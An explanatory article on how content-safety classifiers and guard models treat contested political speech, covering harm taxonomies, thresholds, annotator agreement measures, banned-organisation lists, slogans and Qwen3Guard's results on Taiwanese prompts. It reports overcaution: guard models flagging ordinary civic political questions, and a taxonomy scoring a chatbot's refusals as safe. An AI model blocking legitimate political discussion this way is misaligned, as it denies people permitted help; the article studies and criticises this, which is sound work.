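# How safety classifiers handle contested political speech and disagreement among annotators

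## What a safety classifier is and how it meets political speech

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or acceptable, usually with a category and a score. Social media companies use classifiers to check posts, and AI companies use them to check what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Most text breaks no rule under anyone's interpretation. But contested political speech concerns real movements, parties, leaders or causes, and informed people disagree about whether it does harm. Their disagreement can affect almost every step between writing a rule and removing a post.

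### One post, from rule to action

A hypothetical post from the week a protest leader goes on trial reads, "Traitors get what they deserve. See you all at the courthouse on Saturday." The writer may be threatening the defendant, or may only be looking forward to a conviction. A friend of the defendant might post the same words to mock the other side's slogan. A local reporter might have copied them from a banner and left out the quotation marks.

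Somebody has to write a harm taxonomy before a classifier can judge the post. The taxonomy lists the categories, definitions and exceptions that the classifier will apply. One category might cover statements that encourage violence. Whether the post belongs in that category depends on what "deserve" means, which the definition doesn't settle.

Annotators, who may be people or models standing in for them, then label examples. Suppose ten of them read the post and six mark it harmful. Ten is a realistic number. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had annotators rate about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten people rated each comment, though more than 100 rated some, and the published value is the fraction who objected.

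The courthouse post therefore has a value of 0.6, but a standard classifier trains on one answer per example. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), which used the same Civil Comments data, counted every comment at 0.5 or above as toxic. Under that rule, the post is labeled "harmful". A single answer like this is called a hard label, and it leaves out the four annotators who disagreed. A soft label would keep the 0.6.

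In training, the classifier receives thousands of labeled texts, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If somebody writes nearly the same sentence a month later about a different trial, the classifier might give it a score of 0.74. The operator acts only on scores above a chosen threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the commenting software Talk, describes a default threshold of 0.8. Above it, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a human moderator. The second courthouse post would appear immediately under this default, but its writer would get a warning if the site lowered the threshold to 0.7.

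### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an acceptable text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a classifier that screens chatbot prompts, places the hardest cases near the boundary of the policy. Words about weapons or extremism appear there in dangerous requests, but also in journalism, historical research and support for victims, so a classifier that relies on keywords will block the acceptable texts along with the dangerous ones.

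False positives can also cause political harm. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recall that when platforms automated the removal of extremist content, they also removed documentation of human rights abuses. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody could know how much potential evidence of serious crimes was being lost this way.

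The terms "false positive" and "false negative" both presuppose a correct answer. Publishing the courthouse post is a false negative if the post is a threat, and removing it is a false positive if the post is a quotation. When annotators split six to four against the post, the correct answer is just the majority vote, so a classifier that passes the post is counted as wrong even though four annotators would agree with it. The classifier's error rate is therefore how often it disagrees with the majority.

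### Measuring agreement

How badly annotators disagree is something that a developer can put a number on. The raw percentage of matching labels flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would still match quite often, especially if both called most posts acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: acceptable |
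|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 20 | 10 |
| First annotator: acceptable | 10 | 60 |

They match on 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them called 30 posts harmful and 70 acceptable. If they had handed out those labels independently of each other, both would have said "harmful" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both "acceptable" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually filled:

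κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On one popular scale, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", but its inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs. Kappa also depends on how common harmful posts are. Suppose the same two people both mark 2 posts harmful and 94 acceptable, and disagree on the other 4, with each person marking 2 of them harmful. They now agree on 96 of 100 posts, but kappa drops to about 0.48, because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 92.

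Kappa applies to two annotators who have both labelled every item. Large projects rarely meet that condition, so they tend to use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of annotators and missing labels. Alpha is calculated from disagreement, as α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the 100 posts in the table, it is about 0.53. Social scientists commonly require at least 0.80 before they rely on a set of labels, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

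Neither coefficient depends on what the disputed posts were about, which matters a good deal for political speech. Suppose ten of the split posts in the table attack a left-wing politician and only the first annotator objected, while the other ten attack a right-wing politician and only the second annotator objected. Kappa is 0.52, the same as it would be if all twenty splits were mistakes made by bored annotators.

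### Where classifiers work

Platform moderation is the oldest of four main uses of safety classifiers. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of machine-learning classifiers in moderation to around 2016. York and McSherry recount that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. The pandemic then reduced the number of human moderators and pushed platforms to automate more. Meta has since added large language models as a second opinion on some content.

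The social network Bluesky automates only some of its moderation labels, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). Software assigns six of the nine main labels, which cover sexual material, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the other three, "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". If the courthouse post got any label on Bluesky, it would probably be one of those three.

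The second use is guarding a chatbot. A guard model is a language model that acts as a safety classifier for the chatbot's inputs, its outputs or both. It can check a request before the chatbot answers, and the operator can then allow, block or log the request, or pass it to a person. Political speech takes a different form here. One user might ask for ten slogans in the style of the courthouse post. Another might paste in the post and ask whether it counts as a threat, and a guard model that relies on keywords would block both requests.

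Developers also use classifiers to clean the text on which they train language models. They score the whole collection and drop what the classifier flags. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this with Jigsaw's classifier. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because writers aren't told that their text was dropped, so they can't complain as they could about a removed post.

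The fourth use is grading a model's answers during training. The model produces many answers, the classifier scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The classifier acts as a reward model, or as part of one, so its scores for political speech affect how the finished chatbot talks. Hartmann and colleagues object in particular to using one tool at several of these stages. If the same classifier filters the training text and later evaluates the model, the evaluation cannot expose the classifier's errors, because they are part of the standard it uses.

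### Three generations

The first safety classifiers were trained on labelled comments. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times built it into its comment system. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

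Perspective takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, with further scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive "someone" out of the conversation. The word "someone" is a problem for political speech because a comment that drives one party's supporters out of a thread may keep the other party's supporters in it. The published definition requires a comment to be likely to drive people away as well as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme required only one of the two.

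The score is also easy to misread. Perspective API's archived home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, presented it as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real comment section resembles. On their account, a score of 0.74 does not mean that 74 percent of readers would object to a comment, and it does not measure how bad the comment is.

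OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this generation has to infer the rule from examples that people labelled under the policy, because it is not given the policy itself. Changing the rule therefore means relabelling examples and retraining the classifier.

Guard models with a fixed taxonomy came next. Meta released one of them, Llama Guard, in December 2023. It is a small Llama 2 language model trained further on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) labelled the set under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Politics is not a category, so a political post can violate the taxonomy only if it falls under one of these six, most likely violence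 and hate.

Llama Guard's input contains the category definitions, the conversation and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. If the verdict is "unsafe", the output also lists the categories violated. Assessing the two speakers separately was new. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

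Because the definitions are in the input, a developer could already swap in a different taxonomy without retraining, so the border with the third generation is blurry. The newer models differ in treating the supplied policy as the whole basis for the decision. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a policy and a text and return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. *SingGuard* (2026) sets its model the same requirement for text and images. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) goes further and lets the operator change the active categories and the sensitivity with every request. One of the categories is "Political", and the paper gives the example of a creative-writing site that turns it off. The same system could therefore flag the courthouse post as a violation for one customer and let it through without any political check for another.

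Models that reason from a written policy still depend on human annotators. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind its open models, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, and developers need human labels to test whether a model has applied a policy correctly. Classifiers trained directly on labels also remain in use. OpenAI concedes that one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that such reasoning is slow and expensive. In areas such as self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers on all content and sends only what they flag to the reasoning model.

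### Why political speech is hard

Part of the difficulty is missing information. The same words can be used to report, mock, endorse or threaten, and telling which often depends on facts outside the text: who wrote it, to whom, and in reply to what. Perspective received none of that context, though a guard model at least gets the preceding conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* tried to break the dependence on vocabulary by generating pairs of training examples with the same topic and alarming words but opposite intent. That should help where the wording reveals the intent, as when a user explains that a request is for a history lesson. Even a careful human would have to guess the intent of the two sentences about the courthouse from their wording alone.

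The other part of the disagreement is about what the rule should forbid, and it would remain even if annotators knew exactly what the writer meant. Suppose they all know that the writer wants a conviction and a long sentence, plans no violence and is sincere. Some will still say that calling a defendant a traitor before the verdict and summoning a crowd to the courthouse is intimidation. Others will say that it is ordinary politics and that a rule against it would silence one side of the argument over the trial.

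Platforms respond by writing more rules. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's. Detailed rules can decide whether "traitor" is an insult or an accusation, and whether a call to gather outside a court is a threat. Someone at the company has to make each of those decisions, and on a contested subject part of the public will think the decision is wrong.

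## How harm taxonomies draw lines around political movements

People who write harm taxonomies mostly use four kinds of rule. A rule can forbid attacks on people because of listed traits, such as race and religion. It can forbid support for listed organisations. It can forbid specific acts of speech, such as inciting or praising violence. Or it can flag a whole topic, regardless of what anyone says about it. Taxonomies combine these kinds of rule, and all four are hard to apply to political movements.

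### Protected traits

OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into thirteen categories. Its hate category covers attacks over race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste, but not political belief. OpenAI classifies hateful content about any other group as harassment. Its example is chess players, but the same rule covers supporters of a political party. "Catholics are vermin" therefore counts as hate and "Conservatives are vermin" as harassment, so a site that blocks hate but allows harassment would remove only the first.

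Meta's list is longer but has the same gap. In January 2025 the company renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it. The policy forbids direct attacks on people over race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease, and it protects migrants and refugees from only the most severe attacks. It does not protect concepts or institutions, so a user may attack Islam but not Muslims. The policy protects neither communism nor the people who believe in it.

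Leaving political belief off the list of protected characteristics is defensible. People argue about politics largely by attacking what their opponents believe, and a rule that protected believers would give every party a complaint against its critics. But people are also beaten and killed for their political opinions, which is why the 1951 Refugee Convention names political opinion alongside race and religion. When a taxonomy omits political belief, its rules against threats still cover these people, but its rules against dehumanising language mostly don't.

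Some taxonomies don't specify whether attacking people for their political opinions counts as hate. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes AILuminate, a benchmark for testing chatbots. Meta based the categories of its recent Llama Guard models, including Llama Guard 4 (2025), on the consortium's list of hazards. Both taxonomies describe hate as demeaning or dehumanising people over their sensitive personal characteristics. European data protection law counts political opinions as sensitive personal data, so a European annotator might reasonably include them. But the first Llama Guard gave examples after the same phrase, ranging from race to disability, and didn't mention politics.

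A taxonomy can also take its list of protected identities from the law. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxonomy that Singapore's government technology agency wrote for testing public-sector chatbots. Its hate category covers attacks on identities that Singapore law protects, such as age, nationality, sex and marital status, and a separate category called "Insults" covers attacks over anything else. The paper recommends that other organisations also tie their definitions to national anti-discrimination law. This gives a company a firmer basis for its definitions than its own opinion, but the definitions then vary by country. In Britain, for example, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 2021 that equality law protects the belief that people cannot change sex. A British taxonomy that followed the paper's advice might have to protect people who hold that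 belief as well as the transgender people who object to it.

A list of protected characteristics that omits political belief still requires political judgments, because so many political disputes are about the groups it covers. Meta's 2025 policy revision lets users allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, "given political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". The same allegation about Catholics still breaks the rule. Meta justifies the exception by citing public debate, but that debate could equally be a reason for more protection.

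Some words are also used for both a political movement and a people. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would treat "Zionist" as referring to Jews or Israelis when a post pairs it with content such as a dehumanising comparison or a call for harm. Otherwise, it would allow the word as the name of a political position. A classifier that applies this rule has to infer which meaning the writer intends, often from a single sentence.

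### Banned organisations

A list of banned organisations spares annotators from judging a group themselves, because someone else, usually a government, has already judged it. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, for instance, classifies an entity as terrorist if the United States has designated it a foreign terrorist organisation or a "specially designated global terrorist". When the United States designates another group, Meta's rule covers that group too, without any change to its wording.

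Britain's list of banned groups shows how unsettled such lists can be. In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action, a protest group that had targeted a military site and defence contractors and caused thousands of pounds of damage. According to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026), the ban put the group in the same legal category as Al-Qaeda and Hezbollah and made it a crime to support it publicly. A campaign group counts about 4,200 arrests for showing support since the ban.

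The courts have disagreed about whether the ban on Palestine Action is lawful. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that three High Court judges found the ban unlawful in February 2026 and that five Court of Appeal judges overturned their ruling in June. The Supreme Court heard the final appeal in early November and reserved its judgment, so the ban remains in force for now. The lawyer for the group's co-founder argued that officials had assessed only three of its 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody uses violence or intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations told the court that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, while a third called the claim that the group had targeted the Jewish community a "fundamental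 fallacy". In *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, Green argues that the June ruling matched an already broad law with broad ministerial powers.

Suppose a platform's classifier removes support for any group on Britain's list of proscribed organisations, and a user writes "I support Palestine Action". In June 2025 that was ordinary political speech. By the end of July it could get the writer arrested in London, while someone in Chicago could still say it freely. A classifier trained on labels from the spring would keep allowing the statement until someone retrained it. One that reads the current list at run time would reflect the change within minutes, but it would also need the writer's location to avoid applying British law to users in the United States.

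A classifier would also need to separate support for Palestine Action from other speech that mentions the group. "The Supreme Court should lift the ban on Palestine Action" takes the group's side in a lawsuit, yet most readers would call it criticism of the government. A news report about the arrests contains the group's name and probably the slogan on the placards. Many people also support Palestinians without supporting this group. An operator worried about liability has an incentive to remove all such speech, since a regulator is more likely to penalise it for a missed offence than for a deleted opinion.

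Antifa is harder to list because it has no membership roll. In September 2025 President Trump signed *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (The White House, 2025), an executive order that describes antifa as a "militarist, anarchist enterprise". American law has a procedure for designating foreign terrorist organisations but none for domestic ones, so the order did not make supporting antifa a crime. In November 2025 the State Department designated four groups in Europe, including Germany's Antifa Ost, and it was still adding names in August 2026. Charles (2026) reports in *State Dept. Takes Massive Action Against Group Aiding Antifa, Hamas* that the Italy-based A/I Collective had been designated a global terrorist group. In *Italian 'extremist group' sanctioned for helping leftists evade police*, Crozier (2026) summarises the government's case that the collective provided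 digital tools that help extremists commit crimes.

Those two accounts come from conservative outlets, and other writers dispute their premise. In *Trump's antifa terrorism threat does not exist*, Blazakis (2026) argues that the administration made up a group to spread fear. In *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Patel (2026) warns that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools meant for groups like ISIS against its domestic opponents.

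A classifier has to act on one side of that argument, even if it doesn't settle it. By the wording of Meta's policy, praise for Antifa Ost or the A/I Collective is now praise for a terrorist organisation. Praise for "antifa" in general isn't, because the domestic order added no name to the lists that the policy uses. Somebody who posts "proud antifa" may mean that he opposes fascism, that he belongs to a local group, or that he admires Antifa Ost. A classifier trained to flag the designated groups receives the same text in all three cases. If it flags all three, it extends the government's list to a movement that the law doesn't cover.

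Operators could write their own lists, but they would then have to defend every entry themselves, and a company that depends on governments for licences and contracts isn't obviously a more neutral judge than a court. If operators instead followed each country's list within its borders, they wouldn't have to choose and defend the entries, but they would end up enforcing bans by governments that outlaw their opposition.

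### What speech does

Rules can also name an act, such as inciting, threatening, praising, supporting or endorsing. Llama Guard 4's category for violent crimes covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse them, whoever the criminals are. Such a rule needs no list of groups, so the British courts' reversals don't affect it. It still depends on how the underlying crime is classified, though. Meta's taxonomy for Llama Guard counts unlawful violence against people or animals as violent crime, but puts burglary and arson, as property crimes, under "non-violent crimes". A chatbot that approved of wrecking equipment in an arms factory would therefore be endorsing a non-violent crime under Meta's taxonomy, and possibly terrorism under the Home Office's reading of British law.

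The verbs in these rules are harder to apply than the nouns. "They were right to smash the machines" plainly endorses damaging property, but "I support Palestine Action" might endorse the group's property damage, its aims, or its right to exist. Most rules of this kind also exempt people who report or condemn the forbidden speech, so the classifier has to recognise a quotation even when the writer has left out the quotation marks, as in the courthouse post.

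Slogans are even harder to classify because they leave so much unstated. In September 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, ruled on three Facebook posts containing "From the river to the sea". The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Some people use it to call for equal rights or Palestinian statehood across that territory. Others hear a demand to destroy Israel and expel or kill its Jewish population, and they point out that Hamas used similar words in its 2017 charter.

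One of the three users had put the phrase in a hashtag beneath a video. Another had posted an image that spelled it out in watermelon slices, whose colours match the Palestinian flag. The third, a page administrator, had shared a Canadian community organisation's statement of solidarity, which ended with the phrase. Meta had left all three posts up, and the Board agreed. It tested them against Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement and dangerous organisations, and found no call for violence or exclusion and no praise of Hamas. It relied entirely on the rest of each post, such as the other hashtags or the statement's expressions of solidarity.

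The Board's majority went further, arguing that because the phrase has no single meaning, Meta should not ban it, remove it by default, or even treat it as a signal for enforcement or review. A minority would have presumed that any use of the phrase after the attacks of October 7, 2023 glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly showed otherwise. The two sides would have agreed about most posts that included a paragraph of explanation. But when a post contains only the slogan, and so gives no evidence of what the user meant, the majority would leave it up and the minority would take it down.

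It is hard to make a classifier follow either camp's instruction, and the majority's is the harder of the two. If moderators removed many posts with the slogan in the past, a classifier trained on their decisions will learn to use the slogan as a signal and raise the score whenever it appears, although no one wrote a rule to do so. An operator could test for this by adding the slogan to harmless posts and checking whether their scores rise.

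### Topics as such

A topic rule avoids all these judgments by flagging the subject. The Singapore taxonomy has a "Political Content" group with three categories. The first covers "text that discusses Singapore's domestic politics", which Goh and colleagues illustrate with a request, in local slang, to summarise a day's debate in Parliament. The second covers geopolitics, and its example is a question about how American tariffs will affect the user. The third covers policies on race and religion, and its example is an opinion about school funding. None of this is harmful in the ordinary sense, but the agency says it is concerned that a government chatbot that talks about politics could make the public service look biased and reduce public trust in it.

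The rule on political content is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms but would be terrible for a social network, and the phrase "political content" doesn't specify which of the two the classifier is meant for. Goh and colleagues also treat a refusal as a practical proxy for a safe answer, so a chatbot that declines to summarise proceedings in Parliament scores well.

Other taxonomies keep politics to narrower ground. The table sets the wording side by side.

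| Taxonomy | Whom the hate rule protects | Where politics comes in |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | People with "sensitive personal characteristics" | Election advice, within "specialized advice" |
| Llama Guard 4 | The same phrase | False information about how elections work |
| OpenAI moderation | Eight named traits; attacks on other groups are harassment | No category |
| Meta's Hateful Conduct policy | Ten named traits, with partial protection for migrants | Exceptions for political and religious debate |
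| Singapore public sector | Traits that Singapore law protects; other attacks are insults | Any discussion of politics, foreign or domestic |

Llama Guard's elections category shows how a rule can address political content without flagging politics as a topic. It covers factual errors about matters such as the time, place and manner of voting, and most partisans would agree on the correct answers to those questions.

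### Qwen3Guard and its middle label

Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", but the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it to cover only falsehoods that somebody deliberately invents or spreads about history, public figures or a government's actions. The falsehoods must also be "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or causing social harm. The definition therefore excludes sincere opinions about the government and true statements, however sensitive.

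Whether the model follows the name or the definition depends on its training data, and people labelled only a small part of that data. The team assembled more than 1.19 million examples. They produced many of the prompts by giving a language model keywords for each category and having it write variations, then balanced some of the harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones. Several earlier Qwen models voted on labels for the data that people hadn't labelled. On a validation set labelled by people, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that were flagged), and a perfect score is 1. If political keywords appeared mostly in the harmful examples, the model may have learned to associate those keywords with the label, but the report doesn't list the keywords for this category.

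The model also introduces a label between "Safe" and "Unsafe", called "Controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Operators can choose to treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The "Controversial" label marks disagreement between models, not between people, although it looks like a place to put contested political speech. The team split its training data into halves and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, so that one model was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not trained on, and examples on which the two models disagreed became "Controversial". A larger model later cleaned up the labels. The report contradicts itself about which mixture produces the stricter model. Its preliminary experiments found that extra safe examples make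 a model more permissive, but it then assigns those examples to the strict model.

"Controversial" therefore marks texts whose classification changes when the mix of the model's training data changes. Some of these texts will divide the public, but others will just be oddly worded. The method doesn't compare the judgments of two groups of people, so both models could still confidently give the same label to a post that half the country finds outrageous.

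Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on the choice of mode. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot, the largest model scores an F1 of 82.8 out of 100 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, a benchmark from Nvidia, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The boundary between safe and unsafe content evidently differs between the two benchmarks. The Qwen3Guard report's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator who has to pick one mode can't do. Averaging the reported scores for either mode alone gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model.

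### Qwen3Guard in Taiwan

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested how the political category affects ordinary political talk, using real prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot and post titles from PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board. At least two people labeled each doubtful item and settled disagreements by discussion. About 532 of the 665 prompts in the test set were safe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of which concerned politics.

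Many of the 18 prompts were general talk about public figures or related subjects. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it might mean for relations with China. The annotators regarded this as legitimate civic discussion. The classifier's decision is somewhat defensible here, since an invented statement by a real president could mislead people if someone passed it off as genuine. But that defence would be hard to apply to all 18 prompts, and Chu and colleagues read the pattern as a broad sensitivity to politics. The model seems to follow the category's name more closely than its definition.

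Much of the problem comes from strict mode, which triples the false positive rate compared with loose mode. This implies that roughly 14 of the 21 false positives had received the middle label and that loose mode would have allowed them. The study doesn't report how many of the 532 safe prompts were political, so readers can't calculate what share of harmless political prompts the model blocks. If nearly all the safe prompts were political, it would be unremarkable that 18 of the 21 false positives were too.

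The Taiwanese team's model, a version of Llama Guard 3 further trained on 16,267 local examples, wrongly flagged only about one safe prompt. It had an advantage because its training data came from the same pool as the test and reflected the same annotators' judgments. That is a fair way to build a classifier for Taiwan, but the result is little evidence of whose line between civic discussion and political sensitivity is right, since annotators in Beijing would presumably have labelled some of the 18 differently.

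### Policies supplied at run time

If every country and company wants to draw the line differently, the operator could write its own policy and give it to the model with each text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as does CoPE, a small open model from the company Zentropi. CoPE's developers trained it on the same content under contradictory policies. A post might violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so the model had to use the policy instead of relying on which posts are usually bad.

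For political movements this has advantages. An operator can add Palestine Action to a policy and remove it the same day after a court ruling. Anyone who can read the policy can also see whether it protects political belief or exempts reporting. But someone still has to write the policy, and the model may not apply it as written. When Chu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the Llama Guard policy, it wrongly flagged 7 percent of the safe Taiwanese prompts (about 37), the highest rate of any model they tested. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.6 percent. The policy was written for Llama Guard, which may explain part of the difference, but operators can't count on two models applying the same policy in the same way.

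*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason from a policy sometimes identify a harm in their reasoning and then return "safe", or reason that a text is permissible and then return "unsafe". In the second case, someone who appeals against a removal could receive an explanation that supports the appeal.

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a definition of antisemitism that many governments, including the United States, have adopted. Critics say that it restricts free speech about Israel. Its examples of antisemitism include calling the existence of a State of Israel "a racist endeavor", but the text also states that criticism of Israel similar to that levelled against any other country is not antisemitic. A classifier given the whole document has to reconcile that statement with the example.

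*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 Twitter posts about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Annotators had already applied the IHRA definition of antisemitism to the posts, an approach known as prescriptive annotation, and labelled 17 percent antisemitic. The study prompted the models with no definition, with the definition alone, and with the definition plus its illustrations. Adding the definition alone left most models' performance unchanged or slightly worse. Adding the illustrations then improved most of them, but two got worse. Both were among the three models that did not mention the IHRA when asked to define antisemitism, so the others may have been drawing on what they had learned in training.

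Every model scored higher with a longer prompt that set out five steps, which included looking for sarcasm and quotation and considering whether a post was spreading hatred or warning against it. The best model reached an F1 of 0.66 on the full set. The researchers then removed the steps one at a time. Most models seem to have done better without the step that told them to check the post against the IHRA definition. The definition itself was still in the prompt, so the step may simply have been redundant. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that models apply a definition better when told to.

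The researchers sampled 260 posts on which all eight models contradicted the annotators. About a quarter were quotations or news reports, as were most of the antisemitic posts that all the models missed. The false alarms came mostly from offensive language, tone or stereotypes. All eight models flagged a post saying that weapons made in Israel are used for genocide and ethnic cleansing. The annotators had labeled it not antisemitic because it used no antisemitic trope. Some models also flagged a fan's post about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles a slur.

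Part of the gap is due to missing context, since the annotators could open links, images and replies that were not given to the models. The scores also measure how faithfully a model applies the IHRA definition, so someone who rejects that definition would want a low score on the disputed posts. An operator can openly choose a side in that dispute by supplying a policy at run time, but on this evidence the model may still flag posts that the chosen definition exempts.

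### One slogan under three taxonomies

Suppose a user sends only "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free". OpenAI's moderation categories don't include political speech, so the slogan can only be flagged as hate, harassment or violence. An annotator who reads it as a demand to drive out Israelis or Jews will choose hate, because that category covers nationality and religion, while one who reads it as a demand for equal rights will find no category that fits. The wording is consistent with both readings, so the classifier's score will depend on how people labelled similar phrases in its training data.

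Under the Singapore taxonomy, the slogan counts as political content because it discusses international politics, regardless of its meaning. A slogan for the other side would also count, as would a request for a neutral history of the phrase. A government chatbot would decline all three.

By its definition, Qwen3Guard's political category shouldn't apply, because a slogan about the future can't be demonstrably untrue. The model might still apply it because of the category's name, or might choose "Unethical Acts", which includes hate speech and extremism. The natural verdict is "Controversial", because the slogan fits that label's description almost perfectly. A site would then block the slogan in strict mode and allow it in loose mode.

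## Why annotators disagree and what clearer instructions can settle

Two annotators may label "From the river to the sea" differently because one thinks it threatens Israelis and the other doesn't. They may also disagree because one of them skimmed the post, had never seen the slogan, or wasn't sure whether the hate category covers slogans. A developer who wants to reduce disagreement can't identify the cause from the labels alone and has to find it first.

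### Five causes of a split vote

*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) describes a dataset of 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and racial justice. Five Americans marked each tweet as offensive or not. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which introduced the dataset, prints some of the tweets with their votes, and these serve as examples here. The votes don't show why people chose them, so the causes suggested here are only likely.

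All five annotators accepted "Hello world! What a great day to be alive #Trump2020 #MAGA". If a sixth had called it offensive, the reason might have been a careless click or a strong dislike of Trump. Slips and wavering are probably common. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Some of them were presumably undecided and answered honestly both times, but two people with identical views who each wavered that much would still disagree with each other about a quarter of the time.

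Other tweets are ambiguous. "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" might express delight or sarcasm, and three of the five annotators called it offensive. Others lack context. One annotator objected to "Come on man! Lock'em up!!! #maga", but only the earlier tweets in the conversation could show who "'em" were. *Agreeing to Disagree* reports that tweets that split annotators three to two often lacked context in this way, because they contained pronouns referring to something the annotators couldn't see.

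"Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" is plainly not meant literally, since the writer says so, but two of the five annotators still found it offensive. They had no rule about violent language that the writer explicitly marks as figurative.

The fifth cause is differing values. One tweet praised somebody for "outing #BLACK_LIVES_MATTER as a cult", and the annotators split three to two in favour of allowing it. More context would probably not have helped. A guideline could tell all five how to label the tweet, but those who admire the movement and those who fear it would still disagree about whether the insult is fair.

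*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* cites earlier work in which classifiers' F1 fell from about 0.91 on tweets where all five annotators agreed to 0.62 on tweets where they split three to two. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because another five people might easily have reversed a three-to-two vote.

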